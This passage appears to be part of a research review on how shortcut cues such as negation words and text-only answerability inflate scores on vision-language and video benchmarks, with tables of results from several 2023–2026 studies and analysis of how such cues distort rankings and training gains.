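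The designer of a caption test can put a negation word in every option, as in "A baby is sitting on a bed, not a sofa" and "A baby is sitting on a sofa, not a bed". NegBench's hybrid captions come close to this.

### Ignoring an object or rejecting it

A model can do well on some negation tests by ignoring the negated object. If someone searches a large photo library for "a baby but no laptop", a model that searches only for "a baby" will return mostly suitable pictures, because few pictures of babies include a laptop.

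Kim and colleagues built COCO-Confusion, published in October 2026, to test whether a model rejects an unwanted object or only ignores it. In each search, every picture contains what the user wants, and some also contain what the user doesn't want. In the baby example, all the pictures would show babies, and the model would have to rank those without laptops above those with them. Of the 2,690 searches, 950 name one wanted object and 1,740 name two. They used an object detector to check COCO's human-made labels.

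All the searches contain "no", and the model compares the same search text with every picture, so the word can't give the answer away. Kim and colleagues describe what the model needs to do with a simple formula. If two pictures differ only in whether there is a laptop, then

score(without laptop) − score(with laptop) = −αβ

Here α is how strongly the image's vector registers the laptop, and β is the weight that the search text's vector gives to laptops. Since α is positive, there are three cases:

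- If β is positive, the model prefers pictures with a laptop, as if "no" weren't there.
- If β is 0, the model ignores laptops and the two pictures tie.
- If β is negative, the model rejects laptops and ranks the pictures correctly.

Kim and colleagues argue that CLIP's training does little to make β negative. A caption such as "a baby but no laptop" belongs to a picture without a laptop, where α is 0, so changing β doesn't improve the match. Training also pushes captions away from pictures they don't belong to, which could make β negative if those pictures included babies with laptops. But "no" would appear in all captions of this kind and "laptop" in very few, so they expect the model to learn a general penalty for negation instead, as ConCLIP did. The argument depends on a simplified model of the vectors, so it explains why rejection is hard to learn but doesn't prove that it is impossible.

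The results fit this account. The measure is mean average precision (mAP). For each correct picture, it takes the share of correct pictures down to that point in the ranking, then averages these shares. If four pictures come out in the order correct, wrong, correct, wrong, the shares are 1/1 and 2/3, and the average is 83%. These are the results for the searches with one wanted object:

| Method | CLIP ViT-B/32 | SigLIP2 SO400M |
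|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 63.2% | 61.5% |
| Removing the negated object from the text vector | 73.2% | 78.6% |
| Also penalising pictures that contain the object | 82.8% | 87.1% |

All nine unmodified models, from the original CLIP to the much newer SigLIP2, scored between 61% and 63%. Kim and colleagues don't give a chance level, but a random ranking scores roughly the share of correct pictures. They report that 20% to 50% of the pictures for each search contain the unwanted object, so chance is somewhere between 50% and 80%. The unmodified models may be doing no better than chance, or even worse, as they would if β were positive.

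The method in the bottom row needs no training. A program uses a grammar parser and a short list of words such as "no" and "without" to find the negated object in the search text. It removes that object from the text's vector, then checks each picture for the object and lowers the picture's score if the object seems to be there. The improvement shows that the image encoders can often detect the unwanted object. It doesn't show that they can interpret negation, because the program does that for them. Finding the negated object is also easy here, since all the searches follow the pattern "A car is present but no traffic light".

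Retraining helped less. NegationCLIP, which was trained on captions with true negation, scored 72.9%. Encoders like CLIP are therefore still unreliable for searches that exclude something, unless other software handles the exclusion. The study did not test generative models such as LLaVA, which did much better than CLIP on NegBench.

### When the right answer is anything else

Large language models also still make mistakes with negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to questions from six benchmarks. For example, "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city except Madrid would be a suitable answer. Two of the benchmarks use pictures, so a question about the baby photograph could become "What is the baby not sitting on?"

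This produced 105,048 pairs of questions. The researchers looked only at cases in which a model had answered the original question correctly, so it had the knowledge it needed. They then counted how often it changed its answer when the question was negated:

| Model | Changed its answer, all benchmarks it took | Changed its answer, two picture benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 28.9% | Text only |
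| GPT-5.6 Luna | 48.0% | 61.4% and 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.3% | 73.7% and 68.6% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 62.6% | 77.5% and 72.5% |

Across the eight models in the study, 37% to 71% of the answers were repeats, which are wrong by definition. Gemma 3-27B, an older open model, did slightly better than Claude Sonnet 5 and much better than GPT-5.6 Luna, both recent commercial models. When the models changed their answer, the new one was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city. They were more likely to repeat answers they had given with high confidence.

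Models probably make fewer of these errors in everyday use. "What is by no means the capital of India?" is an odd question, and a model may treat the negation as a mistake. But the study shows that these models don't apply "not" reliably even when they have learned the relevant fact and can recognise the kind of answer required.

Yoon and colleagues also found a shortcut that a word count wouldn't catch. Models tended to repeat the same answer to negated questions of a given type, such as "Paris" for capitals. Almost any city is a correct answer to "What is *not* the capital of Spain?", so a model can do well by always giving the same one.

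Ordinary fine-tuning made this worse. After Gemma 3-12B was trained on negated questions, it changed its answer 96.8% of the time on new questions from the same benchmark, up from 58.1%. But about 92% of its answers to questions of a given type were identical, compared with 9% before training. When its most common answer for that type was the one it had to avoid, it changed its answer 18.8% of the time, down from 34.2%.

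Yoon and colleagues then tried a different training method, which strengthened the model's own shift away from the original answer without teaching it a particular replacement. The model changed its answer 96.6% of the time, and only about 13% of its answers to a given type of question were identical. But when its most common answer was the one to avoid, it changed its answer only 40.2% of the time. Test designers therefore need to include enough questions for which a model's most common answer is wrong, and to report those results separately.

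## How far have shortcut cues inflated reported scores?

A shortcut, such as rejecting every caption that contains "not", can distort published results in three ways. It can raise a model's absolute score. It can make a training method look useful when the method has mainly taught the model the shortcut. It can also rank models in the wrong order, because some rely on the shortcut more than others.

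A shortcut cue can inflate scores without changing how models rank. Suppose two models would score 60% and 65% on a test without cues. If a cue adds 10 points to both, both scores are too high but the second model is still ahead. If it adds 10 points only to the first, the order reverses.

The clearest case of negation words inflating scores is ConCLIP, which beat CLIP by 34 points on CC-Neg but by less than a point on a test in which negated captions could be true. Most recent evidence comes from multiple-choice video questions, which contain many other cues.

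### Answering without the video

Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Watch Before You Answer*, gave seven commercial models the questions and answer options from three video benchmarks, but no videos. These are some of the scores:

| Model, without the video | VideoMME | VideoMMMU | MMVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0% | 9.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-4o | 47.0% | 38.6% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5 | 48.2% | 41.0% | 57.1% |
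| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.3% | 52.7% | 61.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.2% | 61.1% | 63.4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models can answer 40% to 60% of the questions from the text alone. This is somewhat too high, because it includes lucky guesses. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, with a chance c of being right each time, its accuracy is

a = k + (1 − k)c

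which gives

k = (a − c) / (1 − c)

For Gemini 3.1 Pro on VideoMME, k is (0.582 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, or 44%. On the other two benchmarks it is 57% and 54%.

VideoMME's builders had tried to remove questions that a leading model of the time could answer without the video. Newer models can answer many of those that were left. Zhang and colleagues describe four ways in which models do this:

- **Wording.** If the question is how a cookie changes after being decorated, "It becomes more colorful" follows from the word "decorated".
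- **Outside knowledge.** People who descend a cliff usually rely on a rope.
- **Elimination.** Someone who pours cooking oil is more likely to pour it into a wok than onto the floor.
- **Imagined content.** A model imagines a typical cat video and answers that the cat is grooming itself.

Negation markers belong to the first of the four kinds of shortcut, which a benchmark builder can fix by rewriting the answer options. The other kinds are harder to remove because they depend on knowledge of what usually happens in the world, which newer models tend to have more of. In VideoMMMU and MMVU, outside knowledge was the most common of the four.

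Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, averaged 54.6% on the three benchmarks when given 16 frames from each video. It averaged 42.9% on the questions that GPT-5-mini had got wrong without the video. The questions that GPT-5-mini had got right could therefore have inflated Qwen's score by at most 11.7 points, as long as they are no harder to answer from the video than the rest. The true figure may be much lower, because Qwen may have used the video even where it could have guessed.

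Text can also account for some of the progress from one model to the next. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the score without video rose by 4.9 points on VideoMME and 8.4 on VideoMMMU. Zhang and colleagues add that the benefit of seeing the video often stayed flat or shrank as models improved. This is partly because a model that scores 58.2% without the video can gain at most 41.8 points from it.

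### What "solvable without the video" includes

*Video-Oasis* (Lim, Shim and colleagues, 2026) examined 24,416 questions from 14 benchmarks and found that models could solve 54% of them without visual input or without temporal context (the order and development of events). A revised version of the paper reports 55%.

Fewer than half the questions give away their answers in the text. The blind test alone flagged 2,751 questions, or 11%. Models solved most of the rest of that half from captions of the frames, a single frame or shuffled frames. Such questions are poor tests of video understanding, but a model that answers from one frame still has to use the image. The 11% is well below Zhang and colleagues' figures, probably in part because Lim and colleagues used open models, which are weaker than the leading commercial ones.

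On the 11,332 remaining questions, where chance is 25.6%, GPT-4o scored 27.5%, most of the open models scored between 26% and 37%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 46.7%. Lim and colleagues describe the leading models as barely better than random guessing, which fits GPT-4o but not Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 21 points above chance. Both models are now old.

The filter also lowers scores because it removes easy questions along with flawed ones. On a set of 2,945 questions, the open model Eagle2.5 scored 78.0% on the questions the filter would remove and 35.0% on those it would keep, which works out to 62.5% overall. The 27.5-point drop from the whole set to the kept questions therefore combines the effects of removing shortcuts and selecting harder questions.

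### Current models on questions chosen to resist shortcuts

In October 2026, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Index*, published a larger audit, of 115 video benchmarks. They attacked each benchmark with models that saw progressively more of each item, and measured its exploitability as

ε = (accuracy of the best attacker) − (chance)

A benchmark "breaks" at the first stage where the best attacker comes within 5 points of Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had the full video.

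| What the attackers could use | Benchmarks that broke at this stage |
|---|---|
| Answer options only | 17 |
| The question as well | 13 |
| Other questions and their answers | 5 |
| One frame, or captions of the frames | 27 |
| Shuffled frames, or part of the video | 15 |
| None of these was enough | 38 |

The first stage is the closest to a blind caption test. Thirty-five benchmarks broke before an attacker had seen a frame. The share that broke this way was 19% for benchmarks released up to 2024 and 34% for those from 2025 and 2026. Song and colleagues suggest this may be because language models were used to write questions and answers. But a benchmark can also break because it is too hard. If Gemini scores close to chance even with the video, an attacker that guesses will come within 5 points of its score.

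Song and colleagues then collected 840 of the hardest questions that had survived their attacks and tested newer models on them:

| System | With the video | Text only | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, with tools | 79.3% | 18.7% | 60.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with tools | 71.5% | 20.7% | 50.8 |
| Claude Opus 5, with tools | 70.6% | 24.9% | 45.7 |
| Claude Opus 5, fixed set of frames | 56.8% | 21.3% | 35.5 |
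| Human volunteers | 55.0% | 17.5% | 37.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with tools | 54.7% | 23.9% | 30.8 |
| Molmo2-8B, the best open model | 19.0% | 4.8% | 14.2 |

The tools let a model choose which frames to look at and zoom in on them. The leading models of late 2026 clearly get most of their score on these questions from the video. Lim and colleagues reported near-chance results for older models in March, but those results no longer describe the best systems.

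The text-only scores are low partly because Song and colleagues removed every question that the open model Qwen3-VL-8B could answer from the text. As a result, that model scored only 1.4% without the video, far below chance. They also removed questions it could answer from a single frame, so its score of 9.5% with the video is weak evidence of how well it would do on ordinary questions. Claude Opus 5 checked the answers against the frames before a question could enter the set, which may have favoured questions that Claude can follow. As Song and colleagues point out, beating the strongest attacker rules out only the shortcuts they tested.

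*RSVideo* (2026), a test on overhead videos, lets us break down one model's score in the same way. It reports 23.5% with text only, where chance is 20%, then 33.2% with one random frame, 35.1% with shuffled frames and 36.6% with the full video. The wording therefore added about 3.5 points over chance, the single frame 9.7, the other frames 2.0 and their order 1.5.

### Gains that didn't carry over

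The best-known evidence of false gains from training comes from 2023 and 2024 studies of CLIP versions. Hsieh and colleagues trained CLIP on negated captions, which hardly helped on SugarCrepe, and also on hard negatives with replaced or swapped words. In the table, "older captions" are false captions generated by CREPE's program, which also generated the false captions used for training.

| Type of edit | Test | Ordinary training | With hard negatives of that type | Gain in points |
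|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced words | Older captions | 77.1% | 94.5% | 17.4 |
| Replaced words | SugarCrepe | 84.8% | 88.3% | 3.5 |
| Swapped words | Older captions | 68.8% | 94.5% | 25.7 |
| Swapped words | SugarCrepe | 70.8% | 76.2% | 5.4 |

Higher starting scores explain only a small part of why the gains on SugarCrepe are smaller. For swapped words, training with hard negatives removed 82% of the errors on the older captions, compared with 18% on SugarCrepe.

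The measured gain from hard negatives also depends on the baseline. CLIP scored 63.3% on SugarCrepe's swapped captions before any training on COCO, and 12.9 points higher after training with hard negatives. Ordinary training accounts for 7.6 of those points.

One result suggests that the models had learned to detect edits in general. A model trained on captions with replaced words scored 85.1% on the older negated captions, compared with 61.2% after ordinary training, even though its training included no negated captions.

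Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, tested this idea directly with "hard positives", which are true captions changed in ways that keep them true. For a picture of a cutting board next to a pan, the hard positive used "near" and the false caption used "far from". In another part of the test, the original caption was "the crouched cat and the open door", the hard positive was "the open door and the crouched cat", and the false caption was "the open cat and the crouched door".

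As in SugarCrepe++, both true captions had to outscore the false one. Kamath and colleagues compared CLIP with seven models that had trained on hard negatives. These are the results for CLIP and four of the seven:

| Model | Replaced words, original caption only | Replaced words, both true captions | Swapped words, original caption only | Swapped words, both true captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 33.3% | 50.0% | 33.3% |
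| CLIP | 61.6% | 46.8% | 60.5% | 49.6% |
| NegCLIP | 68.6% | 52.1% | 70.9% | 56.7% |
| SVLC | 76.6% | 44.5% | 72.4% | 61.6% |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6% | 48.9% | 72.0% | 61.1% |
| DAC-SAM | 86.9% | 55.9% | 69.5% | 56.5% |

On replaced words, DAC-LLM's lead over CLIP shrank from 26 points to about 2. Its average score was slightly lower for the reworded true captions (0.131) than for the false ones (0.134). Kamath and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which every edit made a caption false. A model could therefore do well by giving a low score to any caption that looked edited.

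On swapped words, however, SVLC and DAC-LLM kept their lead of about 12 points over CLIP, so some of the improvement from training on hard negatives remained after the captions were reworded.

Kamath and colleagues also tried a remedy, training CLIP on 591,753 COCO captions, each with one false version and one reworded true version. On replaced words, the model ranked both true captions above the false one for 58.0% of images, compared with 55.7% after training on false versions alone. This is only a partial solution, because learning to accept one kind of harmless edit didn't help with the other kind.

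SugarCrepe++ later built reworded true captions into a benchmark. Later blind tests also found new cues in SugarCrepe, so even the smaller gains measured on it may come partly from those cues.

Zhang and colleagues also found that GPT-5-mini could answer 30.9% of the questions in Video-R1-260K, a popular training set for video models, without the pictures or videos. They removed those questions and trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the rest. With 16 frames per video, its average score rose from 54.6% to 56.8%. Video-R1, which started from the same model and trained on the full set, scored 52.0%.

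In this case the model trained on the text cues scored lower than before, so the cues didn't produce a false gain and may have prevented real improvement. But removing the cues may not explain the whole difference, because Video-R1 also went through an extra stage of supervised training, and the questions that GPT-5-mini couldn't answer were probably harder.

### Did the order of the models change?

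A cue changes the ranking only if some models benefit from it more than others. In Kamath and colleagues' test of replaced words, SVLC came third of the eight models on the original captions and last when both true captions counted, while DAC-LLM fell from first to fifth. In their test of swapped words, the eight models stayed in the same order, apart from a tie.

The ranking of training methods can also change. On the original captions alone, Kamath and colleagues' training with only false versions scored 73.9% on replaced words, compared with 69.0% for their combined training. A researcher using the older kind of test would have chosen the method that did worse once the reworded captions counted.

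The changes in Zhang and colleagues' results are much smaller. With 64 frames per video, their own model led another, TW-GRPO, by 59.5% to 58.4% on all questions. On the questions that GPT-5-mini couldn't answer from the text, TW-GRPO led by 48.2% to 47.9%. These differences are too small to show that either model is better.

In Song and colleagues' test, the commercial systems rank in the same order whether we compare their scores with the video or how much the video raises their scores. These questions had already passed a filter for shortcuts, so this result doesn't show that rankings on ordinary benchmarks are equally stable.

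### Solvable by a cue, or solved by a cue?

As with captions, a high score without the video shows that a model can answer the questions from a cue alone, but a model given the video may have used the video instead.

Suppose cues give away half the questions in a test, and a model with the video scores 80%. If it ignored the cues, 80% is a fair measure of its ability. If it used every cue, it got all 50 of those questions right in a test of 100, and 30 of the other 50, so its real ability is only 60%. The inflation is somewhere between 0 and 20 points, and the two scores can't narrow it down. In general, if cues give away a share q of the questions and the model scores s, the most they can have added is

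q(1 − s) / (1 − q)

This assumes that questions with cues are as hard to answer from the video as the others.

Subtracting the blind score doesn't reliably give the share of answers that came from watching the video either. If a model can answer a question from either the text or the video, removing the video leaves its answer unchanged, even if it normally uses the video. The video can also lead a model to a wrong answer. *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence*, an audit of four benchmarks on traffic accidents, found that several open models did about as well without the video, and sometimes better. On one of the four, removing it consistently raised accuracy, so the subtraction gives a negative number, which can't be a share of answers.

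Changing the cue while keeping the image the same gives better evidence. Kamath and colleagues did this by rewording the true captions. Among the images where DAC-LLM had ranked the original caption above the false one, it ranked the reworded caption below the false one for 44%. The figure was 24% for CLIP and would be 33% for random scores. Many of DAC-LLM's correct answers therefore depended on the original wording.

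Tests that pair two images with one caption change the picture and keep the wording. They work for individual items, so a researcher can count how many a model still answers correctly after the picture changes.

Lim and colleagues' study provides weaker evidence of this kind. When they showed Eagle2.5 the part of the video that contained the answer, its score rose from 35.0% to 50.8% on the questions their filter had kept, but only from 78.0% to 80.8% on those it had removed. The model seems to have needed that part less often for the removed questions, but it was already getting most of them right, so it had less room to improve.

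A model's written reasoning is less reliable evidence of whether it used a shortcut cue. Zhang and colleagues found that their model's explanations referred to things in the video, while Video-R1's tended to rely on the text, even when both models answered correctly. But a model can choose its answer because of a cue and still mention the video in its explanation.

### Inconsistent answers

A model may also be using a shortcut if it answers a question correctly but fails a close variant. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this in November 2026 with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four, each with an original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout.

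The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, they averaged 85.8%. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

Random errors could cause a drop of this size without any shortcut. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time (0.97⁴) and sixteen in a row only 61% of the time. The choice of questions also matters, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries.

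The errors also seem to come more from visual perception than from wording. Perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text. To attribute the errors to a shortcut, a researcher would have to show that they depend on the cue, for example that a model succeeds on the variants that keep a certain word and fails on those that drop it.

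A model can answer consistently and still be using a shortcut. On CREPE's negation items, a rule that rejects every caption containing "no" or "not" gives the same answer each time an item is repeated, and that answer is always correct.
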